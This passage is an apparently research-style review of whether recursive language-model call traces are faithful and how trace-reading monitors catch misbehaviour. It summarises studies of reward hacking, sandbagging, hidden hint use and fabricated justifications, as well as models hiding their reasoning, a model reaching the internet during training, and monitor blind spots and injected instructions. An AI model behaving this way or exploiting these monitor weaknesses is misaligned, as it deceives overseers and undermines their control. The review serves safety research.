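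The remedy is to replace sub-answers together and divide the credit. Suppose replacing either of two sub-answers alone has no effect, but replacing both has an effect of 80 points. Whichever one the auditor replaces second adds all 80 points, so averaging over the two orders gives each sub-answer 40. This average is the *Shapley value*, which Shah uses for failures that need two bad steps. In a simulated run built so that two of three steps shared the blame, Shah's method gave those two 0.44 and 0.45, and the third close to zero. The number of combinations doubles with each added sub-call, so for larger trees the method samples some of the possible orders.

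In counting tasks, the final answer depends even less on any single sub-answer. In the trained model's long OOLONG run, the two totals differed by 874, and changing all 20 labels in one sub-answer would shift that difference by at most 40, so an auditor would have to replace at least 22 sub-answers to reverse the result.

Later calls can also restore what the auditor removed. If an auditor had changed a label in the first round of the OOLONG-Pairs run, the original label would probably have reappeared when Qwen3-Coder classified the questions again. Macar and colleagues found that single models often repeat an idea after researchers remove it from the models' reasoning. They count how many times they have to remove the idea before it stops reappearing, and measure its effect only in runs where it stops.

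If the root model reads a sub-answer carefully and rightly rejects a planted error, the final answer stays the same. An auditor who counts only changed answers could mistake this for a root model that ignored the sub-answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which studies single models, calls recovery faithful if the model identifies the error and then corrects it, and unfaithful if it reaches the right answer without mentioning any error. An auditor should therefore read the root model's continuation as well as count answers. A root model that writes that it found a conflict and sends out a new subquestion has left a faithful record. The auditor can also make the error harder to reject by changing the source document to match, so that rechecking the document supports the planted sub-answer.

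**A confirming call made after the decision.** In the query 74 run, GPT-5 had concluded that it had enough information before it launched its last two sub-calls, so cutting the trace before them would probably have produced the same name. A confirming call is still a real check if a contradictory reply could change the outcome. To test this, an auditor can replace the confirmation with a plausible contradiction and see whether the root model changes its answer or at least investigates. Deleting the reply isn't an adequate test, because the answer may stay the same whether or not the check was real.

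Some programs make many such calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the results of Zhang and colleagues with prompted models, describes a DeepSeek v3.2 run on OOLONG that lasted more than 12 minutes. The logs show that the program launched new calls to verify answers it had already extracted.

**A subquestion can contain the caller's guess.** "Confirm that Maria Dalmacio won" encourages the helper to agree, unlike "Who won?" If the helper agrees, the trace seems to contain a second opinion, even though the name came from the root model. Replacing the helper's reply might still have a large effect, because the root model may drop its guess when the helper disagrees. That would show that the root model uses the helper's reply, but not that the helper found anything in the document. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separate contexts to protect sub-answers from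 bias in the original question only if the subquestions did not carry that bias.

To test this, the auditor removes the guess from the subquestion and checks whether the helper still finds the name, then inserts a wrong name and checks whether the helper agrees with that too. Only the helper has to run again, so 20 repeats of each version take 40 calls. In the query 74 run, the first confirming subquestion asked an open question about who had won. It was more leading about the anniversary. It asked whether the text indicated the thirteenth year and gave "For 13 years now" as an example of what to look for.

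## What tests of faithfulness have found

No published study appears to have measured faithfulness in a recursive language-model program before and after reinforcement learning. In their November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues tracked how often their models delegated and how accurate the sub-answers were, but neither figure measures whether the final answers depended on the sub-answers. The available evidence comes from prompted systems that delegate, from search agents trained on final answers, and from single models tested before and after such training.

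### Subquestions in separate contexts

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. The model answered every question in three ways. In the first, it wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context. In the third, separate calls answered the subquestions without seeing the original question.

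In the version with separate calls, the model first listed subquestions, some of which depended on the answers to others. It used calls to answer the ones that didn't, and filled those answers into the rest until it had what it needed. It then read the whole list alongside the original question and chose an option. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asked when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

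| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher if the model needs more of its reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
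| Accuracy lost when every worked example has the answer "A" | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | none (a 2.1-point gain, probably noise) |

Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on these measures and the lowest accuracy. The researchers expected isolation to help because a call that receives only the question of when The Shins formed has no information about which answer the user favours, so the user's preference can't bias the result. The row for suggested answers fits this explanation, since splitting the question without isolating the parts made the model more suggestible than plain chain of thought. Isolation didn't remove the bias completely, perhaps because the model received the original question again when it made its final choice.

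Isolation explains less of the result for planted mistakes. Most of that increase, from 9.6% to 28.7%, came from writing the reasoning as subquestions and answers in a single context. The researchers suggest that this format makes the link between the steps and the conclusion clearer. For example, a list that gives 1996 and 2004 leaves little doubt about which band came first.

Even 33.6% is low, because the researchers estimate that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share also holds for the separate-context version, about half of those errors made no difference. The model may have detected some of them and ignored others. But the figure may also overstate how much the answers depend on the reasoning. The model regenerated the rest of its reasoning after each planted mistake, so some answers may have changed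 by chance. Answers may also change more easily under a method that gets more questions wrong.

When users described their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research, the model disagreed with them in 14.7% of cases when it answered subquestions in separate contexts, and in 4.7% when it used chain of thought. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree about half the time. The researchers did not count the difference as better faithfulness, because they thought the model had probably failed to include enough information in its subquestions to infer what the user believed. The model also sometimes left out context that a subquestion needed, got no useful reply, and asked the same subquestion again instead of fixing it.

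The experiment tested one model, which was prompted with worked examples and not trained to delegate. The questions were also easy for it. With examples but no reasoning, it got 79.7% right, only 2.1 points below its score with separate contexts, so for most questions it did not need the sub-answers.

### Wrong assumptions in subquestions

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In their delegated set-ups, a root model (the "orchestrator") sent questions to helpers, copies of the same model in fresh contexts. Only the helpers could search the web, and the root model received only their final replies. These systems were prompted to use recursion, not trained to. The root model wrote each request as a separate tool call rather than using code to launch calls in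 a loop.

Every task required several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates, the growth rates of countries or the launch years of products. The researchers divided the facts into older ones, which the models could have learned in training, and ones too recent to have been learned that way.

| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on recent facts |
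| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, no web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One model with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Root model free to delegate or not | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Root model told to delegate everything | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The researchers tested whether delegation improves accuracy, and it mostly didn't, but the table also contains some evidence about faithfulness. Without web search, the models knew almost none of the recent facts, so when a root model that couldn't search got 66% of them right, nearly all of those answers must have come from its helpers. We can't infer the same for the older facts, because the models could answer about half of them from memory.

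Root models that could choose whether to delegate answered 21% of the items themselves, so those items have no subquestion to inspect. In one case, gpt-oss-120b answered from memory about the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* and gave the wrong year, 2021, and the wrong author. When it had to delegate, it gave the right year, 2018.

A more common problem was that root models added details to their subquestions that the user had not supplied. When the task included a 2026 novel named *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked its helper for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The helper gave the song's correct year, 2015, which was wrong for the novel. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was, it was right for 93% of the older books and 6% of the recent ones.

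The subquestion about the song could still be faithful in the sense used here, because GPT-5 seems to have taken the title for a song, and the subquestion shows what it was looking for. An auditor who compares the subquestion with the user's request can see that GPT-5 added the word "song" and check whether that was right. The error is easier to find than if GPT-5 had made the same assumption without writing it down.

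Another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, is a harder case. GPT-5 asked its helper about a film with that title. The helper's search results contained evidence of the book three times, but the helper guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that year as its final answer. GPT-5 never received the search results. An auditor with a complete log would have them, and so could have more information about the error than GPT-5 had.

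Single agents also added wrong details, but they could see their own search results and change course. They also recovered better from blocked web pages, answering 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Telling helpers to report pages they couldn't open raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation from 0.35 to 0.44, far below the 0.89 it reached when it searched for itself. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

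Root models sometimes overruled a helper from memory. For example, a helper correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, and gpt-oss-120b wrote that it thought the year was 2022 and that the helper was wrong. Such challenges were rare, following only 0.3% of correct replies about older facts and 0.2% of those about recent ones. Root models repeated the same question much more often, after 6.4% and 8.8% of correct replies, respectively. They usually accepted the replies on these tasks, and the questions they sent to helpers were a larger problem.

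The samples of recent facts were small, with 20 prompts about books and 12 about Nobel laureates. The items in each prompt also did not depend on one another. A root model has more opportunities to disregard a reply when it has to combine replies that conflict.

Sub-calls can also answer from memory instead of searching the prompt they were given. *Think, But Don't Overthink* describes sub-calls that did this with real mathematical and physical constants, in prompted recursive programs whose sub-calls could make further calls. In a trace, such a reply would look like something the sub-call had found in the text. The finding comes from reading logs, without a count of how often this happened.

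### Search agents trained on final answers

A search agent trained by reinforcement learning is probably the closest available substitute for a trained recursive program. It writes queries and reads the results until it answers, and it earns a reward if the answer is right. It queries a search engine instead of another model, but like a recursive program, it can either use the reply or rely on what it learned in training.

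*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested a medical question-answering agent before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The agent had to list the evidence for each answer and cite the retrieved text behind every claim. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a stronger model's runs, using only those with correct answers and well-supported claims.

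During training, average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of fabricated claims almost doubled, from 16.5% to 31.8%. A claim counted as fabricated if it had no citation or if the cited text did not support it, as judged by GPT-5.5. The researchers give the example of an agent that reads a guideline and recommends the right heart drug, but justifies it with a figure recalled from memory, a 38% reduction in events, when the trial found 14%.

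Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to answer from memory and fill in the justification afterwards. The fabrication rate fits that account but doesn't establish it, because an agent could also base its answer on the retrieved text and then describe that text badly. Distinguishing the two would require changing the retrieved text and checking whether the answer changes with it. Imitation training had also taught the agent to support its claims, and the later reward didn't encourage it to continue.

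*EchoSpec* (2026) reports another experiment, in which researchers deleted the supporting documents for a set of questions and measured how often Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer. The model declined 47% of these questions before it was trained with Search-R1, a widely used method for training search agents on final answers. After at most 100 training steps, it declined between 3% and 14% across three runs.

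The reward explains this result. A guess that has probability *p* of matching the correct answer has an expected reward of *p*, while declining to answer receives zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. A recursive program trained with the same reward would have the same incentive. Even if every sub-call replied that it had found nothing, the root model would get a higher expected reward by naming someone. The trace would then contain sensible subquestions and honest replies, but the final answer would not be based on them.

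*EchoSpec* found that the models it tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the key evidence was missing than when it was there. It also found that search agents weighed evidence well once they had it, and failed mostly because they ended the search too early.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found less encouraging results on how agents use retrieved text. They examined three families of agents already trained on final answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the reasoning after each search made proper use of the results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent scored 0.564 out of 1, and the best agent they tested scored 0.586.

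The tests also show that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. On a set of simpler factual questions, one version of Search-R1 got 48.0% right and scored 0.685 for using retrieved information. Another version got 48.8% right but scored only 0.241.

Zhou and colleagues did not report these models' scores before reinforcement learning, so the results don't establish that training caused the problem. The judge compared pieces of text, so reasoning that repeats a retrieved fact would pass even if the agent had settled on its answer beforehand.

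### A single model's chain of thought

Researchers have measured the effect of outcome training most directly in single models, whose chain of thought they can cut, edit and compare at many points in training.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Their measure of whether the model uses its reasoning is

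*CIR* = (*D*(*p*₁, *p*) + *D*(*p*₂, *p*) + … + *D*(*p*ₜ, *p*))/*t*,

where *t* is the length of the reasoning in tokens, *p* is the probability the model gives its final answer after all of the reasoning, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gives the same answer after only the first token, the first two, and so on. *D* measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it has written anything and stays there, *CIR* is zero and the reasoning made no difference. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can reach the same answer from the reasoning with and without seeing the question.

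After training, *CIR* was lower on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency was lower on 17. On 18 tasks *CIR* ended below 0.1, which means the model had more or less chosen its answer before reasoning. Accuracy often rose anyway. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, for example, the model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan while its answers improved.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again without letting it reason. On the tasks where both measures had ended low, the model that answered directly did as well or slightly better, by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher. So after reinforcement learning, the reasoning stayed useful only on tasks where the model needed it. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

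Other experiments test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint attached, such as a number supposedly guessed by a Stanford professor. The hint was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the hint even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned it in its reasoning.

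In a second task, the model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs, and soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its reasoning almost never mentioned the tables. A root model would behave similarly if its subquestions described one method while its code used another. In both cases, though, a reader could still find the shortcut in the code.

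These two tasks gave the model an incentive to cheat during training. In the third, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong ones only at test time. As training went on, the model followed the hints about as often as a version they trained with a method modified to keep its reasoning faithful. But when the ordinary model followed a hint, it reported doing so less and less often, so ordinary training on correct answers was enough to make the hints' influence harder to see.

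Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) found a more favourable pattern. They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following, and on mixtures of these. At each stage, a second model read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers that the second model correctly identified, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified.

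On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score in the first 300 steps was 0.06 to 0.17 higher than before training, depending on the training data. After that, scores changed much less, ranging from a 0.04 drop with mathematics to a 0.09 rise with the full mixture. Outcome training can therefore make reasoning more informative, at least for a while. Better performance sometimes went with lower scores, so the gains were not simply a result of greater skill.

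Xiong and colleagues found a less reassuring reason for the gains in the models' attention patterns. Models with higher scores paid more attention to the original prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but when answering they paid no more attention to their reasoning, and often less. The researchers warn that such a model may accurately describe a hint's influence without basing its answer on that description. As a check, they swapped the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer followed. For Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints that did well on this test also tended to do well on the hint tests. The agreement was less consistent for the DeepSeek model.

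The three studies of single models disagree less than they first appear to. Xiong and colleagues started with models that had already learned to write long reasoning, while the other two teams started with models that had not. This difference could matter a good deal, because Yu and colleagues found that a model's reasoning before training partly predicted how it ended up. The studies also used different measures, and a model can mention a hint in its reasoning without relying on that reasoning for its answer. None of the studies supports the assumption that a model rewarded for correct answers will come to rely on its written reasoning.

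### Whether these results carry over

There is reason to expect the traces of recursive programs to be more faithful than a single model's chain of thought. A single model still has access to the whole question while it writes its answer, so information can reach the answer without passing through the written reasoning. In a recursive program, most of a very long prompt can reach the final answer only through a sub-answer, a line of code or something the root model prints, and a full log contains all of these. For example, when code counts labels from hundreds of sub-answers and returns the total, the final answer necessarily depends on those sub-answers.

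Isolation can also keep hints away from the helpers, as it did in the experiments of Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

However, the root model is still a single model with a long history in its context. It can draw on what it learned in training and usually on at least part of the user's question, and it can write any answer after the replies come in. Radhakrishnan and colleagues pointed out that the model can disregard sub-answers that don't fit its biases in this last step, though they expected this to matter less than bias in the sub-answers. They were writing about a prompted model, whereas training with an outcome reward would favour a root model that disregards its sub-answers whenever its own guess is more often right.

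The medical agent's results are the best reason to doubt that isolation is enough. Its evidence, like a sub-answer, came from text the agent had not written, but training on final answers still made the agent worse at supporting its claims with that evidence.

Whether a root model uses the replies to its sub-calls probably depends largely on whether it could have answered without them. Models already know part of the material in medical exam questions, as they did the older facts in *Lost in Delegation*. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning had stopped affecting the answer on puzzles the model could solve directly. When the model can't know the answer and can't read the source itself, ignoring the sub-answers lowers its reward. A trained program would therefore probably depend on its sub-calls when counting items in a very long private document, and do so much less reliably when answering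 a general-knowledge question with a famous answer.

But needing help makes a model depend on its sub-answers only if those answers are good. Xiong and colleagues found that models' reasoning was less informative on harder test problems, and suggest that a model that can't work out an answer may rely on a hint without explaining how. A root model might rely on a guess in the same way when neither it nor its helpers can solve a subproblem.

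Existing methods would be enough for the missing experiment. Researchers could replace sub-answers in a recursive program's runs before and after reinforcement learning, and compare how much the program depends on them. But training also changes which sub-calls the program makes. A trained model that had stopped delegating the easy parts would seem to depend more on its sub-answers, even if it treated each reply as before. Researchers could remove that difference by giving both versions the same saved run, up to the point where the replies arrive. One of the two models would then be continuing a run it hadn't written, so they would also need to test each model on its own runs.

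## Whether monitors that read traces catch misbehaviour

Rerunning a program many times to test its sub-answers takes too much compute to do for every run. Having a model read the call trace takes far less, and may be enough for an auditor who wants to catch misbehaviour but doesn't need to know exactly how the program reached its answer. A *monitor* is an automated reader, usually a language model, that receives some or all of a trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. Nobody appears to have published tests of monitors on recursive language-model programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the evidence comes from transcripts of single models and from teams of agents that researchers prompted to work together.

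### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of misbehaving runs that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 misbehaving test runs and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 90%, its false-alarm rate is 2%, and 90 of its 110 flags are correct. But if only one run in 1,000 misbehaves in ordinary use, the same rates produce 90 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones in 100,000 runs, so more than 95% of the flags are false.

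Most monitors give a suspicion score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also produces more false alarms. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*AutoMonitor-Bench*, 2026) found a similar trade-off when they compared 22 models as monitors on 3,010 responses, half of them misbehaving and half harmless. They also trained a small open model on 153,581 examples, mostly of misbehaviour that is easy to construct. The training helped the model detect similar misbehaviour but did not reliably help with new kinds. This limitation matters for trained programs because developers can't list in advance every shortcut a program might learn.

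### Why an unfaithful trace can still expose misbehaviour

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from text such as its chain of thought. A monitor can fail because the text lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it.

A model's written reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful for a monitor to catch misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. The reasoning leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. OpenAI, where Guan and colleagues work, therefore cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. The researchers also consider faithfulness hard or impossible to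 measure in practice.

In a call tree, a line of code that opens the answer key exposes misconduct even if the subquestions did not contribute to the answer.

Motives can be harder to detect than actions. If the code searches only half of a folder, the trace is good evidence that the search was incomplete, but it may not show whether the root model skipped the other half deliberately or by mistake.

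### A useful but fragile opportunity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for monitoring written reasoning. The position paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, gives two reasons why a chain of thought may expose misbehaviour.

One reason monitors that read traces might catch misbehaviour is that models can't do long reasoning without writing some of it down. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. A long enough series of dependent steps doesn't fit into those layers, so the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious harms to require reasoning of that length, especially harms that involve planning ahead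 and avoiding detection.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have found models writing phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. Propensity gives weaker protection, because a model that doesn't need to write something down might stop doing so.

The argument from necessity applies quite well to what passes between nodes. A sub-call starts with a fresh context, so anything it needs from earlier steps has to reach it as text or through a file or variable, and a full log contains all of these. The argument applies less well inside a node, where opening a forbidden file takes one line of code and hardly any reasoning. A monitor would have to rely on the code to catch this.

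Korbak and colleagues describe the opportunity as fragile because it may depend on how developers currently train models. Larger amounts of outcome training could make reasoning less legible, and so could rewards for reasoning that is short or looks acceptable. Even a reward that only scores the final output might affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. New architectures might let models do long reasoning in hidden states. (A monitor's verdict can also damage the reasoning it reads if developers make that verdict part of the reward.)

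They also caution that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that the written reasoning can look harmless if the harmful part takes place in the model's internal activations. More capable models may also learn to recognise when a monitor is reading. A firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought might rule out training methods that would make models safer. They therefore recommend that monitoring supplement other safety research, not replace it.

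According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers would have to find out which dangerous things a model can do without any written reasoning before they could build a robust safety argument on monitoring. An equivalent test for a recursive program would be to find out what the root model and each helper can do in a single call.

### Monitorability as reinforcement learning scales up

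In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of 13 evaluations for measuring how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. They fall into three types:

- *Intervention evaluations* change something about a problem, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell when the change affected the model's behaviour.
- *Process evaluations* test whether the reasoning behind a correct answer contains a valid route to it.
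- *Outcome-property evaluations* test whether the monitor can detect some property of the result, for example on coding tasks that have no legitimate solution.

The score, called g-mean², is

*g* = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% scores 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all traces at random scores 0.25. Xiong and colleagues used the same kind of score when they tracked small reasoning models through training.

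*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) summarises research by OpenAI, which found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale used for leading models did not materially reduce monitorability. The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer could match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, although it used more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions also improved monitorability, because its answers gave the monitor more reasoning to read.

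One result in that paper did seem to show a decline. During a large reinforcement learning run, the score fell on a test for *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. In an intervention evaluation, they sample the model's answers 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and keep a problem only if the behaviour is more common with the change. Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers without a hint to underperform and 12 with it. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the original method would keep the problem and count the monitor as missing sandbagging that may never have occurred.

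Their correction uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to keep the problem, and the rest to compute the score. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of the problems passed, so they no longer report a score after that point. The apparent decline was therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide sandbagging. The results aren't evidence that monitorability held up either, because by then the model was hardly sandbagging on these problems.

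In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities reported another encouraging result for monitoring. They tested whether models could control their own reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" while thinking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the more than 13 models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced this ability by more than a factor of ten.

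In September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, monitors that saw the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra could also alter its reasoning on request in most cases, while its predecessors usually could not. In some simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and only made tool calls. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, warned against a race into unmonitorability, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

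Astra's results don't establish that the amount of reinforcement learning caused the decline. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra also linked the decline to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. The study found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. Still, developers can no longer assume that findings about the leading models of 2025 will apply to newer ones.

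If a model such as Astra served as the root of a recursive program, the trace would still contain its code and subquestions even if it wrote no other reasoning. A monitor could still read the model's actions but would lose most of its stated intentions.

### Where to put the monitor

A monitor for a call tree can read each node alone, only the root model's turns, or the whole tree.

Reading each node alone keeps every check short, and the checks can run in parallel. It covers sub-calls whose replies the root model never reads. But the monitor can't detect a problem that arises only when several harmless-looking parts come together, and its false alarms add up. If the monitor falsely flags a share *f* of harmless nodes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run with *n* nodes is

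1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a monitor falsely flags 1% of harmless nodes, and its errors are independent, a harmless run with 400 nodes has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98% chance of at least one false alarm and would average four. A run of 400 nodes is realistic, since Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 417 sub-calls per run after training on short tasks. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless runs, the monitor could falsely flag only about one node in 40,000.

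The errors won't be fully independent. Code fills in most subquestions from a template, so a monitor that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify many others. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the monitor would flag either every node of a harmless run or none, and only 1% of harmless runs would have a false alarm. The actual rate lies between 1% and 98%, and developers would have to measure it on complete runs.

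They could also require several flags before raising an alarm. With the same 400 nodes and independent errors, a harmless run has nine or more flags only about 2% of the time. A threshold of nine works for misbehaviour that recurs across the tree. If 20 nodes misbehave and the monitor detects half of them, the run reaches nine flags about 97% of the time. But the threshold will almost always miss a single serious act, such as one node opening the answer key.

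A monitor that reads only the root model's turns avoids most of this accumulation of false alarms. RLM-27B, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on demonstrations, averaged 6.5 root turns per run. At a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, the monitor would flag about 6% of harmless runs. The root's turns also contain its plans and the code that launches the sub-calls, so they are the best place to look for a forbidden file or a suspicious pattern of delegation. But the monitor would miss anything that happens inside a sub-call with its own REPL, and any wrong sub-answer that goes straight from a variable into the final answer.

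A monitor that reads the whole call tree can compare what the root model requested with what the helpers returned and what the code did with it, but the tree can be too long to read at once. The sub-calls in an average run of Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 670,000 tokens, more than twice what fits in GPT-5's context window. A monitor would have to split up a trace of that size, perhaps by running as a recursive program itself, in which case someone would have to check the monitor's own call tree.

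Developers can combine monitor placements by running a lightweight check on everything and passing suspicious runs to a more thorough monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes such a system at OpenAI. Probes first check for patterns in a model's internal activity, then reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. During a training run in September 2026, a model reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

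A second reader reduces false alarms but can also reject correct flags. If the first check catches 80% of misbehaving runs and the more thorough second reader confirms 90% of those, together they detect 72% of misbehaving runs.

### Reading steps or finished traces

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, compared monitors that read a solution one step at a time with monitors that read it whole. Three leading models each answered 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The researchers recorded whether each final answer was correct and which step contained the first error, using the judgements of physicists and a debate between models. Eight models then served as monitors, checking the solutions for errors. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions.

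The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions that the monitor passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Monitors that read the finished solution, without being told the right answer, averaged 0.637. Monitors that judged one step at a time, without seeing later steps, averaged 0.614. A flag on any step counted as a flag on the whole solution.

The difference is small, and both scores are poor. Step-by-step monitors located the first error exactly in 19.6% of faulty solutions, compared with 26.1% for monitors that read the whole solution. They also missed more faulty solutions, 42.2% compared with 38.3%. By these figures, both kinds of monitor raised false alarms on roughly 35% of sound solutions, so the step-by-step monitors' lower score came mostly from missed errors.

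False-alarm rates varied widely, and the weaker monitors did worst. When checking step by step, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged 3.3%. But even Fable 5's rate would be a problem in a large call tree. If a typical sound solution has ten steps, 3.3% per solution corresponds to about 0.3% per step. At that rate, a harmless run with 400 independent checks would have about a 74% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

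A monitor that reads each node of a call tree alone has even less context than these step-by-step monitors, which could see all the earlier steps. But a subquestion, unlike most steps in a derivation, is meant to make sense by itself. The experiment therefore supports giving monitors context, but we can't infer from it how large the benefit would be in a call tree.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave monitors the correct answer. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.796, but the gain in detecting errors came from solutions with wrong final answers, which monitors flagged 30 percentage points more often. On the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error in the reasoning, detection fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

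The researchers then told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly when it was given no answer. When told that the wrong answer was correct, it passed the same solution in 55% of those cases.

This matters for outcome training because developers usually have a reference answer for every task, and a monitor given these answers would look much better. But it would mainly catch wrong answers, which the reward already penalises. It would be no more likely to catch a program that copied the correct answer from the key. The errors in this experiment were ordinary mistakes, and most did not affect the conclusion, so the figures don't measure how often monitors would miss deliberate misbehaviour.

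### Finding where the harm begins

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors could locate misuse in an agent's transcript as well as detect it. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In others, the agent follows a harmful instruction in a tool result, such as an email. In a recursive program, a root model could split up a harmful task in the same way, and a helper could follow a harmful instruction in a document it reads.

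For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a stretch that begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In their main example, the stretch runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the stretch. These are results for the open model Gemma 4, with thresholds that keep false alarms to at most 10% of harmless transcripts:

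| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks flagged | First flag in the harmful stretch | Injected instructions flagged | First flag in the harmful stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
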